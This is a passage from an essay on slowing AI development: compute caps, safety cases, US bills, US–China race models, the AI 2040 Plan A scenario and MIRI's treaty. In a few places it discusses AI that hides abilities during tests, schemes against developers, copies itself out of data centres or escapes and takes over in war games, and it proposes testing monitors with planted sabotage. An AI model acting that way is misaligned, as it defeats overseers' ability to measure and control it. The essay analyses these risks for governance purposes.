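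The best reply comes from Lifland and colleagues, who work with Westover at the AI Futures Project. They call waiting periods and limits on computing power imperfect proxies for the real goal of reducing risk. A limit on computing power applies equally to a careful company and a reckless one. If auditors could measure risk, a company would have a good reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, and development could go faster whenever the case for safety was strong. They consider a well-run system of this kind ideal, but accept that it would need more preparation and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it.

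One example of a limit is 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and five such companies would together create a risk of about 45% if their risks were independent. So a tolerable limit would have to be far lower, and auditors would need to distinguish between very small probabilities, which nobody can do yet for this kind of risk.

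Westover also wants a science of risk assessment, but would slow AI development by cruder means while researchers work on it. A government could combine the two approaches by starting with a compute cap and relaxing it for companies whose safety cases persuade the auditors. If a safety case were disputed, the company would remain under the cap, and the auditors would not have to justify stopping it.

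### What Congress might allow

Three bills before the US Congress would give the government some power to tie capability steps to safety milestones, but none has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards.

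The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it in November with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. That would answer part of Westover's objection to systems that only block dangerous releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and to maintain a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

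Once the bill became law, the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI will most likely match the best human AI researchers before then.

### Choosing what to limit

The SAFE AI Act's wording would let officials limit either capabilities or inputs, so they would still have to choose a measure.

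| Basis for a limit | What it measures | How a company could get round it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | Use better algorithms | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the raw model predicts text | Make the loss look worse; rely on reinforcement learning | After pretraining, or earlier if the developer forecasts the loss |
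| Capability index | General ability of the finished model | Hide abilities during tests | After training |
| Safety case | Risk from the model with its safeguards in place | Select favourable evidence; avoid revealing tests | Before use or release, depending on the rules |

Measures that can be applied before a model is trained are poor guides to how dangerous it will be, and more informative ones are available only once the model exists. Loss and a capability index work best together, because if a company shifted its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the index would still reflect gains that loss could miss. A regulator could learn little about risk from either, so safety cases would remain useful even if auditors could reject only the worst ones.

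Much less of the debate has been about the milestone that would allow development to continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that progress in monitoring AI, and the share of development work that AI does, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. One possible milestone is a test in which auditors plant acts of sabotage in a company's records and count how many the company's monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted acts, the auditors could be about 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of similar acts. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted acts. A company could run that many tests fairly cheaply, but the results would be little evidence of whether its monitors could catch a kind of sabotage that none of the auditors had thought of.

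## A verified international slowdown: AI 2040 and the MIRI treaty proposal

A slowdown lasting many years would probably need an agreement with China, and governments would have to reach it before anyone built superintelligence. Two groups have proposed such agreements in some detail. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants the two countries to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

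### Why rivals may race when neither wants to

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence may be easier to stop than if it were a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that rushes may destroy itself even if its rival holds back. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

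Whether the country should rush then depends on how much it would mind a world led by its rival. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at zero. If neither country rushes, the result is halfway between its own leadership and its rival's. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the average value to this country for two invented values of a world led by its rival.

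| What happens | Rival-led world worth 50 | Rival-led world worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 67.5 | 45 |
| Only this country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 35 | 25 |

If a rival-led world is worth 50, the country should do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is going slowly or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The two governments might race only because each expects the other to, and inspections could be enough to stop them. If a rival-led world is worth nothing, the country should always rush, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. The best strategy switches from matching the rival to always rushing when the value of a rival-led world falls below about 11. A government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous may rush in either case.

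Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In its model, two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology. Each learns more about it over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

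The model has three main factors: how much each state knows relative to the other, how much performance it has to give up for safety, and its enmity, or how much it would hate to see the other win. In the model, greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely. For example, Britain would probably not cut corners to get a new weapon before the United States, but Russia might.

Whether a closer race between states is more dangerous depends on how hostile they are and how far behind the trailing state is. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Someone far behind gives up, and someone level with the leader can win honestly, but someone slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting corners. So if the trailing state catches up, the danger falls when the states are very hostile and the trailing state is already fairly capable, but rises when they are less hostile or it is a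 long way behind.

Safety research can also backfire. Suppose a state uses a weak version with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful version carries a 30% risk. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk it takes. After the switch, further improvements would lower that risk. A more hostile state might have used the powerful version from the beginning, so the first improvement would have helped too.

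### What Plan A proposes

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligent AI led to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what governments should do instead, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

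Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, describes its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid AI companies to let AI improve itself at explosive speed. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, though not the models themselves or their customers' conversations. Several companies in several countries would be able to reach the frontier. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it.

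To enforce the deal, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and look for the large data centres that hold most of them. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, reports that the team expects to locate 98.5% of all chips this way. Nearly all of them would go into data centres that the other country could inspect.

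Inspectors could start without new technology, by switching the chips off and checking by touch that they were cold. That would be very expensive, because idle chips can't serve customers. Kokotajlo would prefer to fit existing data centres with equipment that lets them run AI models but not train new ones. He estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

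Publishing research is meant to help with enforcement as well as safety. A monthly auditor can miss something, and a company can misbehave between visits. If companies had to publish records of their research as they worked, rivals could use their expertise to spot dangerous experiments and would have good reason to complain about them. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He considers full publication perhaps the least likely part of the plan to happen.

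Publishing would also let other developers catch up, which the AI Futures Project wants. If AI is improving explosively, a company six months ahead might gain enough power to take over a country. At a slower pace, the same lead would matter much less. Publishing would also let voters and customers find out whether a company had trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate.

The scenario has four main stages.

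| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment |
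| About 2040 | Once the alignment problem is solved, AI takes control of critical safeguards, such as those on nuclear weapons, and then develops superintelligence |

The second pause comes at that level because the AI Futures Project thinks people could still contain such systems even if they were untrustworthy. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and AI systems from other companies would monitor it. People would use the best work from these systems to make later ones more trustworthy. If alignment still wasn't solved by 2040, the pause could continue.

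Life would change very fast even during this slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government gives everyone an income. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be frightening to live through, and says he would welcome a more cautious approach if it could last.

### Why 2040 and not later

A longer delay would give people more time to solve alignment, but the deal would be more likely to collapse before the delay ended. Arms control agreements have a mixed record. The American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, but the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

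Secret projects are another reason not to wait too long. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build on a small budget, and pandemics and nuclear war would remain possible in the meantime. Kokotajlo says ten years is a round number close to the best length in the team's modelling.

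He also argues against people who think secret projects make a slowdown pointless. If a project with 1% of the world's chips could build superintelligence in two years, companies with most of the other 99% could do it much sooner, so continuing the race would be even more dangerous than these people think. If superintelligence needs many chips, a secret project would be slow. This argument is a good reason not to prefer a race just because of secret projects, but it doesn't show that a treaty would hold. If superintelligence needed very few chips, both the race and the treaty could end badly.

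### If the deal collapses

Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres throughout the 2030s. If the deal collapsed, they would have a large overhang of computing power. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and might be only a month away by 2033.

That is why the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". One method could be to make new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Another could be for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, so that each could seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo would use both methods, and other countries could take the place of Canada and Mongolia.

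Tom Davidson points out that this threat is weaker than nuclear deterrence. If China broke the deal and the United States destroyed China's new chips, China would destroy America's in return, and much of the American economy might depend on them by then. An American president might prefer to do nothing. Kokotajlo replies that the harm to the attacker is deliberate, because governments shouldn't destroy data centres over a tariff dispute. Knowing they would be harmed too, they would do it only to prevent something worse.

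That seems right for an obvious attempt to take over the world. It is less convincing when a country claims to have solved alignment and its rivals can't tell whether this is true. Kokotajlo accepts that the rivals might then gamble that the country's AI is safe.

Davidson would instead restrict computing power and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would still need time to build data centres, so computing power wouldn't jump suddenly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers to let computing power grow, since people can't uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much computing power. Kokotajlo's argument depends on somebody destroying the chips if the deal fails, and Davidson's version would leave fewer chips to destroy.

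### What a detailed scenario is good for

A treaty can require both sides to verify compliance without explaining how, but that omission is easier to notice in a year-by-year story. AI 2040 tests Plan A against an imagined secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, working out how the project would get chips, how much electricity it would use and how fast its AI would improve. It also has to specify what people would live on after losing their jobs.

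Because the story is detailed, critics can correct specific parts of it. In the published version, American regulation starts with the China deal. Partly because of criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. The benefits would begin sooner, and China would have more reason to believe the Americans were serious.

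The project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. Governments often agree to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system has escaped or something equally alarming has happened. About ten games began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

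Some of these games still went badly. In roughly two, governments limited computing power without checking how companies used it. Alignment research made little progress, a new American government lifted the limits, and AI eventually took over. The games are a useful warning that the time gained by a slowdown can be wasted, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because players act on what they already believe. In the standard games, for example, the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

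A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

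Plan A assumes that America makes good decisions, but tries to have every other country behave realistically. It therefore can't show that the American government would choose this path. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians may never see AI and competition with China as a single problem. The same reader thought that a government alarmed enough to make such a deal would probably take over the AI companies, which doesn't happen in the story.

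### MIRI's proposal for a halt

The AI Futures Project calls shutting AI development down "Plan S" and says it might even be better than Plan A. A group at MIRI has drafted a treaty that would do much of what Plan S describes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop developers from training more capable general AI. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

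The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the upper limit would allow.

Nobody would be allowed to keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A group trying to train a forbidden model in secret would therefore need many more chips or years of computing time.

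The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the rules harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to keep preventing the same abilities. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues would find unacceptable even if it were possible.

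Checking compliance would rely on inspectors at data centres, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Developers with permission for medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Countries could respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

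Development could resume when the danger had passed. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open, but suggests that researchers should have been solving alignment problems successfully for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue the work. They might decide to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

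AI 2040 accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but doesn't count on that being enough. Kokotajlo thinks a treaty would probably collapse before a decades-long halt ended, and that such a halt would forgo many benefits of AI. If he became convinced that such agreements could last, he might support a halt instead.

Part of the proposal is already out of date. It was meant to halt development before AI could do much of the work of building its successors, because after that governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Better algorithms also mean that training with 10^24 operations produces a more capable model than it did when the proposal appeared. A treaty signed now would probably need lower limits and some control over the models that companies already have.

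### Computing power outside the deal

Carlsmith thinks countries could monitor chips fairly well but doubts they could monitor research on algorithms. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, whereas a small group of researchers is easy to hide. As algorithms improve, any chips that inspectors missed become more dangerous.

He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. The table shows how long a secret project would take to match a leading developer that had stopped. The last column uses the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025.

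| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every eight months | Sixfold improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

These times may be too short, because research would probably slow if governments banned most of it and secret projects had few chips for experiments. AI could speed it up again, though. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, especially if it tightened its limits as algorithms improved. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He is much more doubtful about a halt lasting decades.

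Plan A has to last about a decade. At the halving rate, a secret project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would match the leader in about four years. To delay this to 12 years, algorithmic research would have to run at a third of its usual speed. That may be possible, but publishing research makes it harder, because the secret project could read everything the legal projects discovered.

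In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader argued that governments should restrict publication above all, because AI had advanced quickly through researchers sharing discoveries such as the transformer. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors shared a secret method for building superintelligence cheaply, either government could use it without the other knowing. Publishing the method would give it to everyone, so once somebody had found it, neither secrecy nor publication would be safe. Slowing the search for more efficient algorithms therefore matters more than deciding who may read the results.

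### Deciding when to continue

A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods, decide whether its next model is safe, and keep those methods from its competitors. An international regulator would find this much harder. If Chinese officials helped judge an American model, the American government would expect everything they learned to reach Beijing. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is harder for rivals to approve further development together than to stop it.

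Plan A deals with this by publishing the methods in advance. Each country would still regulate its own companies, and other countries could object. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because Chinese intelligence agencies have probably stolen many of the algorithms already. Regulators could still make mistakes, and he most fears that they would approve a dangerous system early in the deal, before they have had much practice.

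MIRI's proposal postpones the problem, because nobody could move to a more capable general model during the halt. That makes the early years simpler, but countries would still have to agree on when to resume. If the halt collapsed before they agreed, they might have learned little about making advanced AI safe. Carlsmith would rather use the time for alignment research, including research by AI, and approve new steps as the evidence improves.

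He also warns against demanding something close to proof before development resumes, because people face other dangers while they wait. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year, and thinks the first few years of delay would easily cut the risk from AI by more than that, though later years might not. For people alive today, he uses a yearly death rate of about 0.75%, much lower than Bostrom's 2.5%, which is one reason he favours a longer delay.

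### Who would hold the power

Governments might have to watch researchers very closely to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. Carlsmith finds such surveillance frightening, even if AI could protect some people's privacy. An international project that developed all advanced AI, or one country strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone, could itself become dangerously powerful. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian countries.

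MIRI's group replies that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is strong if the people building it can control it. If they can't, the comparison is between a possible tyranny and human extinction, and many people would accept some surveillance to avoid extinction. But they would still have to live under the treaty, perhaps for decades. The group suggests keeping officials' powers narrow, being open about how they are used, and sharing control among several countries.

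Under Plan A, each country would keep its own regulator, and Kokotajlo gets frustrated when people say the plan would create a global one. Open research would make it harder for one company or president to build secret loyalties into AI. He thinks almost everyone has an interest in preventing this, since even an ambitious chief executive might lose a struggle to become dictator.

This makes Plan A less centralised than MIRI's treaty, which would start with an executive council of two countries. But America and China would still dominate. Astral Codex Ten calls the other participants "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but people in India or Brazil might reasonably also want a vote on humanity's future.

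### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI, but they are far from adopting either plan. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents following a September summit. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

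An incident channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't show either country what the other is training. The AI Futures Project would want inspectors and reliable lists of chips well before a crisis, because most of the shutdowns in its war games came too late.

China's shortage of computing power gives it a reason to want a deal. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably still believe that waiting favours them, but might welcome an agreement if they concluded that they couldn't catch up. The same shortage could make American leaders less interested in a deal, because they may expect to win.

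That confidence could be dangerous because Chinese developers are perhaps eight months behind, which may be close enough to win by cutting corners. If relations are hostile, their position is much like the one Stafford and colleagues worry about.

The gap also gives China more reason than the United States to worry about cheating. If each country hid 1.5% of its chips, the secret American project would have about 13.5% as much computing power as all of China, while the secret Chinese project would have less than 0.2% of the American total. Negotiators might therefore need to limit the amount of computing power each side could hide, rather than allow both the same percentage.

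Amodei, who thinks a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, puts coordination with China last among his three steps. In 2024, according to Carlsmith, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries the technology's benefits in return for their support. MIRI's group estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so it would reply that the United States can't gain enough time alone.

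Kokotajlo's revised order, with American regulation first, is closer to Amodei's. It also fits the negotiations better, because Congress can act while talks with China continue. Some preparations would be useful under either plan. For example, Kokotajlo would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them, because if the Chinese government wanted a deal but didn't know where thousands of smuggled chips had gone, it couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding them.

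## Whether development must pass through particular stages

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both put several stages between today's AI and superintelligence. Even if every route leads to the same technology, the choice of route can determine when it arrives, who is still alive then, who holds power, and what people are free to do.

### The technology completion conjecture

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conjectures roughly that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technology completion conjecture. A basic capability is general, such as flying faster than sound, so the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone will build a particular aircraft. The conjecture is plausible because there are usually several ways to reach a capability, and progress in other fields keeps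 making them easier.

The conjecture is only about which technologies people eventually have. Ten technologies can arrive in about 3.6 million different orders (fewer if some depend on others), and every order ends with the same ten.

Suppose AI makes it much easier for a small group to seize a country, and three years later auditors learn to detect AI systems that are secretly loyal to such a group. If the chance of a successful takeover is 5% a year, the chance of one before the defence arrives is about 14%. If the defence comes first, that risk largely disappears. Both technologies exist after three years in either case, but if the defence came second, a dictator may already be using AI to stay in power.

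Some early events have effects that nobody can undo, and extinction is the clearest case. Early leads in power are less clear-cut because they often fade. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use it to stop others catching up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some ways this might happen with advanced AI, including AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space. Even if everyone eventually had good spacecraft, the first to arrive might already have claimed everything worth having and be able to defend it.

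Rules can also bind people long after those who wrote them have died. The US Constitution of 1787 forbids depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators.

Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and call an outcome locked in if it has become very hard to reverse. A simple model of path dependence is an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back along with another of the same colour. The economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues used similar models in the 1980s to study competing technologies. After many draws the share of red balls settles, with equal probability, anywhere between 0% and 100%. Three reds in the first three draws raise the expected final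 share of red to 80%, but three in a row when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raise it to only 51.5%.

If the person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the share always tends towards 50%, whatever the first draws were. So early events determine the outcome when early success makes later success more likely, and matter much less when something counteracts an early lead. AI development has both tendencies. A company with better AI can use it to build even better AI, while published research, departing staff and theft help its rivals catch up.

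### Carlsmith's three factors

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) offers a way to compare routes by separating how hard it is to keep control of advanced AI from our civilisation's competence, meaning the range of difficulties we could handle. The difficulty depends on technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which training methods tend to produce AI that schemes against its developers, or how much performance an AI loses if people must be able to read its reasoning.

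The overall chance of avoiding failure is then

Σ P(difficulty) × P(avoiding failure | difficulty)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Difficulty of alignment | Chance that it is this hard | Chance of avoiding failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 60% |
| Very hard | 30% | 10% |

The total is 55.5%. A programme that raised the 60% to 80% would add eight percentage points, while one that raised the 10% to 20% would add three. For this kind of reason, Carlsmith warns against planning only for the worst case, which could lead people to neglect ordinary safety work or accept a very coercive world government. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard. If the chances were 10%, 30% and 60%, the two programmes would be equally good.

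Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of avoiding failure. In "victory", people keep control and get the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits. He would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

Competence depends mainly on three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, which includes making the outside world harder for AI to attack. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast the danger. Capability restraint is the ability to slow, stop or redirect development when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak torch for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to wait until the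 way is clear (capability restraint).

The aim is to keep each developer's most powerful system within its "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system the developer could develop and use safely. When capabilities research moves faster than safety research, as in the earlier two-speed example, the developer's most powerful system ends up outside that range.

The factors can partly replace one another. Suppose a company believes its next model will be 10 points inside its safety range, on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but its estimate has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the model has a 16% chance of being outside the range. Tests that halved the error would cut this to about 2%. Without them, the company would have to stay 20 points inside the range to be equally safe. The best score on the index rose by 20 points in the year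 to November 2026, so at that rate the better tests would save the company six months of waiting.

There are usually several developers, and one with excellent tests and self-control can still be harmed by another that has neither. Carlsmith therefore also counts things developers share, such as published safety research, common tests, and laws. He adds a broad category for how well society works in general, including health, education, and the quality of government.

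Carlsmith's basic model puts capability on a single scale, so the only choice is how fast to move toward superintelligence. Order matters when AI can improve in several ways at once. Carlsmith says the model extends naturally to this case, where the task is to avoid dangerous regions. For example, AI that is excellent at finding software flaws but poor at repairing them is in a more dangerous region than AI that is good at both. Two developers could start and finish with the same AI abilities, but only one might pass through that region.

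### One path and its intermediate goal

Carlsmith calls an intermediate goal a "waystation". A good waystation makes the remaining steps much easier. His examples include a global pause, safe AI that does alignment research, a coalition of countries concerned about safety, a ban on autonomous general agents, and much better ways to see what is happening inside AI systems.

One path uses AI to make a global pause possible, then uses the pause for alignment research. In the first stage, AI helps governments negotiate and verify an agreement. Carlsmith points out that this may not help much if the real obstacle is political will. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance that governments will want a pause and an independent 50% chance that they will be able to verify one, the chance of a verified pause would be 5%. Perfect verification would raise that only to 10%, while increasing the chance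 of governments wanting a pause from 10% to 50% would raise it to 25%. The two may not be independent, though, since governments might become more willing to pause once they know that verification is possible.

A pause strengthens restraint, but it doesn't by itself produce safety progress or reliable tests of risk. Researchers must be allowed enough computing power to make safety progress, and governments need tests they trust to know when development can resume. If the pause collapses before either is ready, developers could use algorithms accumulated during the pause to jump past the safety range. Anyone who wants a pause as a waystation should therefore prepare the safety research and the tests before it starts.

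MIRI's preferred path also begins with a pause but relies on enhanced people for the alignment research. Carlsmith warns against assuming that human motives would make such people safe. He thinks that we are comfortable with other people largely because society limits what any one of them can do, and that history gives little reason to expect humans to refuse power over everyone when they could easily take it.

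Some earlier plans centred on a "pivotal act", a single use of powerful AI that would drastically improve the situation. Carlsmith dislikes the idea partly because it tends to assume that disaster is otherwise the default. He also thinks looking for one decisive act can mislead people about what kind of improvements they need and how hard they are to make.

This framework does not require any single waystation. If alignment turns out to be easy, developers might reach superintelligence safely without any of them. If it is very hard, they will need a lot of safety progress and enough restraint to wait for it. They could get these in several ways, and people can work towards several waystations at once. The framework helps people find the weak point in a plan, but it gives no probabilities, so two people who accept it can still prefer opposite plans.

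### Viatopia

Carlsmith's framework ends with safe access to superintelligence. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what society should aim for beyond that. Viatopia is his term for an intermediate stage that puts society on course for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness know that climbing to higher ground will help them decide where to go.

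MacAskill prefers this to designing a utopia, because past generations were often confident about the ideal society and now look badly wrong. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". Superintelligence would raise many huge problems at once, and a list of the most urgent ones doesn't settle, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security.

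Some of what a viatopia would contain is useful for almost any goal. John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for a whole society: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Society would also need to be able to choose its direction. People would have the chance and the motivation to reflect on their values, better arguments would tend to win, and a wide range of futures would stay open. The arrangement would also have to be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

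One version is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time working out what the best society would be.

How much this matters depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* discusses the possibility that there are enough of them that society would probably reach one without aiming carefully. In that case, surviving is most of the task, and people can leave more to ordinary markets and politics. Such futures might instead be rare. In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, the future is on average worth a tenth of the best possible, so the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it only to 10%, while making every surviving future near-best would raise it to about 80%. The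 result depends almost entirely on the figure of a tenth, which rests on disputed moral judgements.

Keeping options open is itself a choice that people can reasonably oppose. MacAskill says that a teenager with no plans can still know that a good education will keep their options open. But in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, because the parents believed that high school would draw the children away from their religion and community. Those parents saw the extra options as a threat to the life they thought best.

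The same disagreement could arise about the future. Someone who believes it would always be wrong to create conscious digital minds wants that option closed now, while someone who believes such minds could have wonderful lives may regard each year of reflection as a loss. A viatopia also could not keep every option open, since it needs protection from anyone who would overturn it. Its designers would have to decide which options to protect and which to forbid, which would require some view of what is good.

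Keeping options open appeals mainly to people who are unsure of their own values and trust their successors to reason well. Suppose people must choose between two permanent constitutions, and the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. If they think each is equally likely to be right, choosing now is worth 60 on average. If a generation of reflection would let them choose correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 84, and is better unless it carries more than about a 29% risk of losing everything. But people who are already 95% sure of the answer expect 96 from choosing now, so they have no reason to wait. MacAskill's argument that past generations were confident and wrong is a good reason to be less sure, although it won't persuade everyone.

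### Whether a pause could become permanent

Critics of pausing AI fear that a pause meant to preserve options could remove the most valuable one, developing superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing it would be worse than running a moderate existential risk, and that there may never be a better time to try.

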